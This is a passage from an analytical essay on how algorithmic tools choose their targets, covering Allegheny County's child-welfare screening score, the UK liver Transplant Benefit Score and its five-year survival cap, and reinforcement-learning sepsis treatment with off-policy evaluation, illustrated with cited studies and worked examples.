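| Wrong prediction | The tool used another person's jail record | Correct the record and recalculate the score |
| Missing information | The caller says the violent partner has moved abroad | Add the fact to the model and see whether its forecast improves |
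| Wrong objective | Removal is likely in a year or two, but the children are safe now and a relative is already helping | Ask whether the supervisor would still close the report if the forecast of removal were certain to be right |
| Worker's error | The supervisor trusts a parent who is lying | Look for later harm in records that the agency does not produce |

De-Arteaga and colleagues could isolate the first explanation because of the wrong scores in 2016 and 2017. The interviews support the second and third, but they do not show how many overrides each explains. Supervisors already have to write down their reasons for overriding a high-risk default, so the county could sort a sample of those reasons by explanation and count them.

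Workers' errors are the hardest to detect. When a supervisor closes a report, no investigator visits, and a court is less likely to remove the child, whether or not the child is safe. Closing the report therefore makes the supervisor's override more likely to look correct in the records. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures have this problem.

### How a recorded label departs from harm

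In *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), Guerdan and colleagues, whose interviews with data scientists showed how target labels get chosen, give a causal account of what can go wrong with those labels. The paper identifies five sources of bias in the labels and offers a framework for working out which ones affect a particular decision. It also finds that only a small fraction of earlier experiments on people working with algorithms examined anything related to this bias. Experiments that treat the proxy as the truth will count people's decisions as errors when they pursue the real aim instead.

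In Allegheny County, the label depends on what the authorities do as well as on what happens to the child. Write H for serious harm and R for removal. Then

$$P(R\mid x)=P(H\mid x)\,P(R\mid H,x)+P(\text{no }H\mid x)\,P(R\mid \text{no }H,x).$$

Two hypothetical children each have a 20% chance of serious harm. The first child's family is in regular contact with public agencies. Among children in such families, courts remove 60% of those who suffer serious harm and 5% of those who do not, so the first child's chance of removal is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. The second child's family has little contact with agencies, and the corresponding rates are 30% and 1%, so the chance of removal is 6.8%. A model that accurately predicted removal would rate the first child more than twice as high, although both children are equally likely to suffer serious harm.

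Past decisions also distort the label because an investigation can bring help that makes removal unnecessary, just as intensive care can be the reason a patient did well. The second version was also trained only on the 45,801 child records, out of 82,211, in which workers had chosen to investigate. If they chose partly because of worrying details that never entered the database, the model will overestimate the risk to children whose records look similar but whose calls were less alarming.

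Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that a model like theirs may predict how the authorities respond rather than how much danger a child is in. To check, they linked the scores to records from the main children's hospital. After a report scored as high-risk, a child's odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times those of other reported children. For injuries classed as abusive, the ratio was 1.46. They used cancer as a placebo test because abuse does not cause it, and the ratio of 1.23 was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

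This is evidence that the score tracks harm, but it is weaker for some children than for others. The ratio for abusive injury was 1.23 among Black children and 1.60 among other children. The placebo test failed among children who were not Black, with a ratio for cancer of 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). For them, the score may partly reflect poor health or frequent hospital use.

### The case against predictive optimisation

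In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that these difficulties extend beyond one county. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that predict something about an individual's future with machine learning and base a decision on the prediction. Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and concluded that the same flaws recur across applications and are hard to fix by technical means. These flaws include predicting a target that differs from what the decision-maker cares about and assuming that a good prediction will lead to a good decision.

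They conclude that people should consider any such system illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws, because the flaws undermine the benefits that are supposed to justify it.

Given one randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home and one whom no court removed, the second version of the Allegheny tool scores the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for sorting thousands of calls, but it is weak evidence about one family. A forecast of removal also does not show what a visit would achieve, and the tool's designers write that an investigation can harm a family as well as lead to services. The county's review describes seven discussion groups in which parents, lawyers and social workers were mostly negative about such models. One of their suggestions was to give the money to families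 instead.

The argument is less decisive about what to do next. The county has to screen its calls somehow, and without the tool its workers would go back to reading the same records with less time and no common standard. Whether that would be better for children depends on how well workers decide with and without the tool.

### The reply from the designers and the county

The county's main defence is that it never meant the tool to decide alone, so critics should judge the decisions workers make with it. In its review, the county reports that before 2016 workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk reports. These figures are persuasive only to someone who already trusts the tool's scores, because those scores define "risk" here.

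*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides better evidence, though two of the three researchers helped to design the tool. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that workers could choose to close. Before the county introduced the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 3.3 points. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change was among high-scoring reports, where the default applies. For removals, the researchers also used abuse reports as a comparison group, since workers must investigate those whatever the score.

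These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers using the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compare workers using the tool with workers who had no tool. They call Cheng and colleagues' comparison purely theoretical because the county has never let the tool decide. A tool that would produce a wide racial gap on its own can still narrow the gap when workers use it, if it makes their decisions more consistent. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gap barely changed in the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues, which cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports.

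Rittenhouse and colleagues also find that false positives and false negatives fell for both Black and white children. But they define both kinds of error by whether a child was later removed from home, so this finding does not address the objection that removal is the wrong target.

The county also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), removals in the six months after an investigation fell significantly once the tool was in place, while the fall among abuse reports was smaller and not significant. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% among abuse reports, so the tool was probably not the cause. According to the department's full evaluation report, the evaluators could not fully separate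 the tool's effect from that of simultaneous policy changes, or say what would have happened without COVID-19.

The strongest support for tools of this kind comes from a randomised trial of a similar score that Grimon and Mills ran in Colorado. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers had access to the score. Injuries do not depend on the agency's decisions in the way removals do, so this result largely avoids the proxy problem. The results suggest that the score freed workers to concentrate on other features of the allegation. *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills's later paper, adds that access to the score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations among low-risk children. Only 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the racial result may not carry over to Allegheny County, where about half of reports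 involve a Black child.

The trial supports giving workers a score but not making decisions by score alone, because the workers who had it could still disagree with it and may have accounted for much of what the model left out.

### The tool today

In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use. On one page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". On another page with the same title, it says the score predicts future involvement in child welfare. Neither description matches the target label, which is a court-ordered removal. A screener who relied on the first would mistake a high score for a direct estimate of danger.

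The changes the county hopes to make, listed in its 2024 review, include better training, feedback to screeners on when their overrides help or hurt, and evaluations of the tool's effect on child safety. The county may also replace the single score with several for different outcomes, so that a worker could see when a child is likely to be removed from home but unlikely to be, say, seriously injured.

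## UK liver transplants: maximising survival over five years

The UK's liver transplant service tries to estimate how much an intervention would help each person, whereas the software in the US care programmes predicted cost and Allegheny County's tool predicts removal from home. When a liver becomes available, a program predicts how long each suitable patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. But the program counts only the first five years of survival, so it ignores most of the life that a transplant can add for a young person.

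NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ allocation, counted 781 people on the UK liver transplant list in its annual report for 2024–25. It introduced the current system, the National Liver Offering Scheme, on 20 March 2018. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and then to patients within each centre by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024).

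NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) traces the new objective to a working group that, in November 2013, began comparing ways of offering livers. The group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by "transplant benefit". NHS Blood and Transplant's description for clinicians, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives much the same aims: more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the list.

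### How the score ranks patients

The formula is the Transplant Benefit Score. For a patient with record x and a donor with characteristics d, it is

$$\text{TBS}=\mathbb{E}[\min(T(1),5)\mid x,d]-\mathbb{E}[\min(T(0),5)\mid x],$$

where T(1) is the number of years the patient would live after receiving this liver and T(0) the number without any transplant. The "min" means that someone who lives for forty years after the operation counts as having lived for five. The scheme works in days, so the highest possible score is about 1,826.

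Allen and colleagues fitted a statistical model for each half, one to the records of people on the waiting list and the other to the records of people who had received a transplant. The inputs are 16 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis, blood results and tumour size, and 6 about the donor. When a liver reaches this stage, the program calculates a score for every patient whose blood group is suitable and whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's, then ranks them by score.

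Before the launch, Allen and colleagues simulated three ways of ranking patients, using registrations that were not in the models' training data. The first rule used only predicted survival on the list, the second used only predicted survival after transplant, and the third used the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the list and years of life under each rule with what had actually happened, and chose the third rule.

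The algorithm's developers explained that they chose the five-year limit because five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote this explanation in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

Clinicians have some discretion, though less than Allegheny's supervisors. A transplant centre has 45 minutes to accept or refuse an offer. If it refuses, the liver goes to the next patient. The centre cannot accept the liver and give it to someone else. Centres often refuse offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), a monitoring report, records one patient who was offered 34 livers. But a doctor who thinks the score has placed a patient too low cannot move that patient up.

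### Patients and livers outside the score

The score applies only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, and only after several other groups have been considered. Super-urgent patients come first, followed by patients with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer), some other prioritised children, and people whose chronic liver disease has suddenly become acute. People who need a bowel, heart or lung as well as a liver come next. If surgeons can split the liver, children and small adults get the first offer of the smaller part.

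The remaining livers go to adults and larger children on the ordinary list. A random draw sends 10% of these livers to people with "variant syndromes", conditions such as intractable itching that can justify a transplant on grounds other than failing liver function. The program ranks these patients by time spent waiting. In the scheme's first ninety months, excluding the first wave of COVID-19, the draw sent 4,419 livers to the list ranked by score and 491 to the variant list.

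The score also does not apply to livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure. The centre in whose zone the donor died gets the first offer and may choose any patient on its own list. Centres can therefore use these livers to help people whom the score ranks low. Such livers made up about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors in the ninety months.

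### What the five-year limit does

Consider two invented patients who are both suitable for the same liver.

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Years with a transplant, counting only the first five | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Years with a transplant, counting all | 12 | 30 |
| Gain, counting only the first five | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Gain, counting all | 11.3 | 27.6 |

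The older patient has almost twice the capped gain and gets the liver. Without the cap, the younger patient's gain would be more than twice the older patient's. All the forecasts in the table are correct, so better data on these two people would not change their order.

Extending the limit modestly would not necessarily change the ranking either. Suppose that between the fifth and tenth years after a transplant the older patient would live 3.4 more years on average and the younger one 4.2. Their ten-year gains would be 7.1 and 6.1 years, so the older patient would still come first. Most of the younger patient's advantage comes after the tenth year, and forecasts that far ahead rely on records of people who had transplants decades ago, under different care.

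The cap has a second effect, which is easier to miss. Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant comes to about 4.5 years for most groups. A number that is nearly the same for everyone cannot affect the order much. The score then becomes roughly

$$\text{TBS}\approx \text{constant}-\mathbb{E}[\min(T(0),5)\mid x],$$

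which ranks people by how soon they would die without help. The designers set out to rank by benefit, and the short horizon largely turned their formula back into a ranking by risk.

### Scores by age in Edinburgh

Researchers calculated how large the effect would be for patients like those a transplant unit sees. They began with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The researchers combined these records with representative synthetic data and worked out what the score's two models would predict.

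| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days after a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD, the severity score the UK used before 2018, is based on a few blood tests. By UKELD and its American and European equivalents, the two age groups were equally ill. Yet the older group's median benefit score was nearly double the younger group's, with little overlap. Three quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, and three quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by only 26 days between the groups, so nearly all of the gap in benefit scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant.

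Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for a transplant (a UKELD of 49). Many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to reach the same score. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the researchers also examined, did not prioritise by age.

These are calculated scores from one unit and do not show who received livers. But the same researchers note that after the scheme began, liver allocation across the UK shifted from younger to older patients, as one would expect from the calculation.

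### Could the younger patient wait?

The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever. In practice, a patient who doesn't get one liver stays on the list and may get another. This is a serious argument for treating the older patient first, because the younger one is more likely to live until the next offer.

Let p be the younger patient's chance of getting a later liver if the older one goes first, and q the older patient's chance if the younger one goes first. Leaving aside the time spent waiting, the two patients can together expect

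$$\text{older first: } 12+30p+2.4(1-p)=14.4+27.6p,$$
$$\text{younger first: } 30+12q+0.7(1-q)=30.7+11.3q$$

years of life. If q is 0.2, treating the older patient first gives more years of life only when p is above about 0.67. If the aim is just to avoid deaths on the waiting list, treating the older patient first is better whenever p is greater than q, which here means above 0.2.

So when p is between 0.2 and 0.67, the scheme's two aims lead to different choices of patient. The working group had asked for the fewest deaths and the longest survival as if one system could be best at both. The five-year limit resolves most of these conflicts in favour of fewer deaths, although the developers seem to have chosen it because of the data they had.

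The value of p also depends on the ranking. If older patients with higher scores keep joining the list, a younger patient can be passed over for one liver after another, and the assumption that they can safely wait becomes less and less true.

### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, waiting-list mortality fell significantly and patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplant did not get worse, which is an obvious worry when livers go to people closer to death. The Edinburgh researchers note that death rates also became more equal across age groups.

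The table continues the record with figures from the monitoring report, showing what had happened to adults on the ordinary list a year after they joined. The remaining few per cent left the list for other reasons.

| Joined the list (year from 20 March) | Had a transplant | Still waiting | Died or became too ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 19% | 11% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 18% | 10% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 14% | 11% |
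| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 19% | 8% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 27% | 9% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 25% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 26% | 8% |

The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant fell by almost half in the scheme's first year, doubled by the first year of the pandemic, and has since settled a little below its old level. The improvement is even smaller over two years. Of those who joined the waiting list in 2022/23, 12% had died or become too ill within two years, compared with 12–14% before the scheme. The share still waiting after a year has risen to about a quarter.

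Other things changed besides the scheme. During the first wave of COVID-19, from 27 March to 9 July 2020, centres could use livers for any clinically urgent patient and the ranking did not apply. Livers from brain-dead donors also became scarcer. Surgeons transplanted 819 of them in the year before the scheme and an average of about 657 a year afterwards. With a fifth fewer of these livers, the slight fall in the death rate is a better result than it looks.

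The score's contribution to the lives saved is harder to determine. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the score may measure need better than the old formula did, or that the change from regional to national lists may have helped very ill patients in areas that previously had too few livers. Comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot separate these explanations from the effect of ranking by benefit.

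None of these figures could have revealed the problem with the cap. A death at 30 and a death at 65 each add one to the count of deaths, and survival one year after transplant does not show how many patients live for thirty. To check the other aim, more years of life, the monitors would need to estimate the years lost with each death, or at least report deaths and waiting times by age as well as in total.

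### Liver cancer and the survival forecasts

The scheme also had a fault in its predictions. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the model of survival on the waiting list predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score. In the first three years, excluding the suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely directed livers to patients with cancer.

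The model was a fairly simple regression, and anyone with access could read its coefficients. However, the developers had fitted separate models for people with and without cancer, using different data sources, so no single coefficient represented the effect of having cancer. To see the fault, someone had to change the diagnosis in one patient's record and compare the two predictions. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients in the cancer model's data may have been younger or healthier in other respects.

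The quarterly figures in the monitoring report, added together, show that 80% of patients with cancer who joined the list in 2018/19 had a transplant within a year, slightly more than the 76% of 2016/17. Since the score rarely selected these patients, most presumably received livers by other routes, such as from those that centres allocate themselves. The figure then fell to 55% for those who joined in 2020/21, and 20% of that group died or became too ill for a transplant within the year. The pandemic contributed, because centres suspended their less urgent patients from January to April 2021.

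NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models on 4 October 2022. Among patients with liver cancer who joined the list in 2023/24, 68% had a transplant within a year, compared with 61% of all adults on the ordinary list. These figures are consistent with a successful correction, but they don't show how many of the livers were allocated using the score.

On 23 May 2023, after discussion in two of the scheme's committees, the organisation also removed the effect of being in hospital from the non-cancer models by setting that factor to zero. The factor had been statistically significant, so a purely predictive approach would have kept it. There can be good reasons to leave it out of a rule that allocates organs. For example, admission depends partly on local practice and the number of free beds, and a doctor could raise a patient's score by admitting them.

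### Which faults better forecasts would cure

The cap and the cancer error both made some patients' scores too low, but the two faults needed different fixes. One way to tell such faults apart is to ask what would happen if every survival forecast were perfect.

| Problem | Source | Would perfect forecasts cure it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years after the fifth count for nothing | Objective | No | The 2022 update left the limit in place |
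| Quality of life while waiting counts for nothing | Objective | No | Recommended for inclusion in the draft of the 2025 review |
| Cancer raises predicted survival without a transplant | Waiting-list model | Yes | New estimates in October 2022 |
| A software change alters who appears as a named patient | Program | No | Reversed after eight days in September 2019 |

The last of these was an accident. An untested change entered the liver scheme when NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019.

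The low scores of younger patients probably have more than one cause. The cap would produce them even with perfect forecasts, as the invented pair shows, but the waiting-list model may also overestimate how long some patients would survive without a transplant. A patient's waiting-list record ends at the transplant, so if doctors gave livers to the patients deteriorating fastest, the records that continued belonged to healthier patients. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases of this kind in the waiting-list data, together with the limited follow-up, may make the predicted benefits inaccurate. Re-estimating the models could reduce these errors, but it would not remove the effect of the cap.

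### Who noticed

A patient group identified the problem with the cap three years before the scheme started, needing only a description of what the formula counted. In feedback submitted through official channels in 2015, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group wrote that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain. It added that the model left out the extra years of life lost when a younger person dies, and the damage long waits do to careers and the chance of having a family.

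The monitoring committee could see outcomes, and according to a joint statement by patient charities, this monitoring led to the adjustment for liver cancer. Outside researchers examined the predictions. In March 2023 the *Lancet* published Attia, Rowe and Harrison's *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter from a group that included several of the Edinburgh researchers. Its subtitle refers to the importance of transparency.

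Patients had trouble finding out how the scheme treated them. Narayanan and colleagues summarise a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions. She learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and his team. She could see how much her age counted against her by entering different values.

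In the same investigation, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest this is somewhat overstated, since some younger patients could reach a high score if their disease became urgent enough.

Official publications about the scheme list its inputs prominently, and a reader who saw "age" among them might well assume that including it helped younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues argue that what a system predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs do. They also note that a 2024 paper on the scheme discusses the five-year limit among other limitations without mentioning that it lowers younger patients' priority.

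The same four researchers had argued against predictive optimisation in general, but they do not reject it here, because someone has to divide scarce livers among many people at short notice and survival is easier to predict than crime. They suggest three possible remedies for the age bias: collecting better data, adding a constraint so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or removing age from the inputs, which is the option they like least.

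A reader defended the scheme in a comment on their essay, citing a *Lancet* reply by Raj and colleagues, who point out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If so, some low scores that look unfair may reflect a real difference in benefit.

### What patients asked for

NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the whole scheme, including its goals. The British Liver Trust, a charity helping with the consultation, invited patients to contribute in March 2025 (*Your voice matters*, 2025). It said the recommendations would go to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers, who make the final decision.

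Seven patient organisations replied jointly in April, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood.) They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age, to look beyond five years now that more data exist, and to publish the calculation in a form patients can follow. They also asked whether the adjustment for liver cancer had worked.

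The charities' other main request was that quality of life on the waiting list should count in deciding who gets the next liver. The score measures only survival, so two patients with the same forecasts get the same score even if one is working and the other is too ill to leave the house. One person who received a transplant at 39 described waiting for more than three years, losing their job, income and social life, and spending the days asleep on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned to end their life if things got any worse. The charities acknowledged that quality of life is hard to compare across diseases.

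Doctors know about such suffering, and centres can take it into account when they allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support's later statement, *NLOS* (2025), calls these livers a lifeline for some of the charity's members because they let clinicians make up for part of the disadvantage under the score. The charity asks NHS Blood and Transplant to keep this arrangement until a revised scheme has proved fair. If a national ranking for all livers used the present score, doctors would lose their main way of correcting it, even though allocation might look more consistent.

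### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant presented its draft recommendations to charities and the public in two webinars on 23 September 2025. The details below come from PSC Support's 29 September response to version 11.2 of the draft, and the final recommendations may differ.

According to that response, the draft proposes a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It recommends that age should not enter the new scheme "as an unadjusted variable". Patients would be able to appeal against their priority, and a calculator would show them and their doctors how a score is calculated. Patients with variant syndromes and cancers would join the same system as other patients, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. The draft also calls for clearer objectives and a design that the organisation can change more quickly.

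The present score already depends mostly on need, so moving to a score based on need would be a smaller retreat from benefit than it appears. The proposal would make this dependence explicit, and people could then debate what "need" should include. It would also give up trying to direct livers to the patients who gain the most years. Anyone who still wants to do that would instead need a score that counts survival beyond five years.

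Whether removing or adjusting age is an improvement also depends on the aim. If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same UKELD score, a score without age will miss some of the people in most immediate danger, and deaths on the list may rise. Such a score also would not credit younger patients with the extra decades they could live. It would treat equally ill people alike, which is a defensible aim, but different from the two that the working group set out in 2013.

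Including quality of life means deciding how much survival to give up for it. According to the draft, no validated measure exists for this setting, and even with a good measure, someone would still have to choose how much weight to give quality of life. Designers of organ allocation in the United States have put this kind of choice to people through structured comparisons.

An agreed change may also take years to reach patients. PSC Support, citing the draft, says that adjustments the scheme's own advisers had approved had still not been made after more than five years. It wants NHS Blood and Transplant to make them before or alongside the redesign, and to give the redesign enough resources, including suitable IT systems, so that later changes can be made quickly.

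NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (November 2025) reports that statisticians were examining the recommendations' likely impact and helping to digitise organ offering. In *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), Manas, the organisation's medical director for transplantation, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the specialist who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about the score's implausible results. The allocation rules that took effect on 3 October 2025 still rank patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

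## Sepsis treatment: rewarding survival in intensive care records

Unlike the liver scheme, which ranks patients once for each organ, sepsis treatment in intensive care requires doctors to adjust drugs many times over several days. Researchers have tried to improve those decisions with reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward over a series of steps. The best-known system rewards survival, which is much closer to what doctors want than health cost or removal from home, but it is hard to tell from a record of who survived which decisions helped.

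In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, describes the traditional approach, which is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stop helping, and then start a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about how best to balance fluids and vasopressors.

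### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program on records from 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units.

The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was zero at every step until the end of the record, when it was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

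To compute a policy, the program counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. It then solves

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s')+0.99\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. The factor 0.99 makes a reward one step later worth 1% less, so a late death counts almost as heavily as an early one.

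Suppose a patient's next state will be either a stable one worth 80 or a worse one worth 10. If 60% of similar patients became stable after a litre of fluid, the fluid is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10), or about 51. If 70% became stable after a vasopressor, the vasopressor is worth about 58, so the program recommends it. The program repeats this calculation for all the states until its recommendations stop changing.

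The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In the test hospitals, doctors gave patients vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. The researchers estimated the policy's value at 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, and the doctors' at 56.9.

### What a survival reward leaves out

Doctors do not always aim to keep a patient alive. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. This was sensible for training, but a program in use would be applied to such patients before anyone had decided to withdraw treatment, and it would keep recommending whatever it predicted would keep them alive. The reward is also +100 whether a patient recovers fully or needs dialysis for life.

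Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made a different objection, arguing that the program should target short-term goals, above all avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets. Treatments that improve short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can even worsen survival. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival at 90 days because it is what matters to patients.

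The reply is convincing on the choice of goal, because a proxy such as blood pressure would have made the objective worse. However, using survival gives the program much less to learn from.

### One outcome for many decisions

A typical patient's record has about thirteen steps and one outcome. If the patient dies, the death counts against every decision, including the good ones. These errors average out over many patients only if doctors choose treatments for reasons unrelated to the patients' chances of survival. But doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, so aggressive treatment and death are correlated in the records.

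In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. The group included three of the AI Clinician's creators and used records from the same hospital.

Suppose 60% of the sickest patients die despite full treatment. If survival scores +100 and death scores −100, full treatment averages −20. Doctors almost never leave such patients untreated, so the records contain no result for that option. A program that gives untried options a starting value of zero will choose no treatment, because zero is higher than −20. The reward is not at fault here, because a program maximising survival would treat these patients if it had good evidence about what happens to them without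 treatment.

The treatments available to a program also affect how often it chooses each one. When Gottesman and colleagues gave a program ventilation as its only treatment option, it chose to ventilate patients noticeably more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors.

The recommendations also depended on how the researchers grouped patients. When they repeated the clustering with 100 groups from a different random start, the recommendations matched the original ones only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, they matched only 14% of the time. Recommendations that change this much with arbitrary technical choices are unlikely to reflect a stable fact about treatment.

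Designers can give a program more to learn from by adding rewards along the way. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* bases its rewards on the estimated odds of death at each step, as the researchers' clinical colleagues advised. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of patients having surgery, gives +15 if the patient avoids kidney injury and −15 otherwise, and subtracts 1.75 for each step with low blood pressure. Avoiding kidney injury is therefore worth about as much as avoiding 17 steps of low pressure. Rewards like these are easier to learn from, but someone has to decide how much each outcome counts relative to the others, and can get it wrong.

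### Estimating a policy from other doctors' decisions

Nobody can responsibly try an unproven policy on patients just to see how many survive. Researchers use off-policy evaluation instead, which estimates how a new policy would do from records of decisions made under another one. A common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would do:

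$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is patient i's total reward, and each fraction compares how likely the new policy and the doctors were to choose the action the patient received.

In an invented example, 100 patients are in the same recorded state, with one decision each. The doctors gave little fluid to a quarter of them, while the new policy would do so 80% of the time.

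| Treatment | Patients | Survived | Average reward | Weight per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fluid | 25 | 20 | 60 | 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2 |
| A lot of fluid | 75 | 45 | 20 | 0.20 / 0.75 = 0.27 |

The doctors' average reward was 30. After weighting, the first group counts for 80% of the total and the second for 20%, so the estimate for the new policy is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52.

The same table could arise even if the amount of fluid made no difference to survival, so this large improvement may not be real. Suppose 50 patients were mildly ill, with a 90% chance of survival, and 50 were severely ill, with a 40% chance. The doctors could see the difference at the bedside, but the record did not show it. They gave little fluid to 20 mildly ill patients and 5 severely ill ones. Of these 25 patients, 18 + 2 = 20 would survive, as would 27 + 18 = 45 of the other 75. The new policy's true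 value would be 30, the same as the doctors' policy. The estimate would be too high because the weights correct only for differences that the recorded state captures.

Long records cause another problem because the weights multiply at each step. If a policy and the doctors agree half the time, they agree on all 13 steps for about one patient in 8,000. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatment the learned policy recommended. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13.

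Under one version of the method, never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors scored as the best policy, because the only patients whose treatment matched it were well enough to need neither. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a later sepsis project, describes the same problem and does not use these statistical estimates at all.

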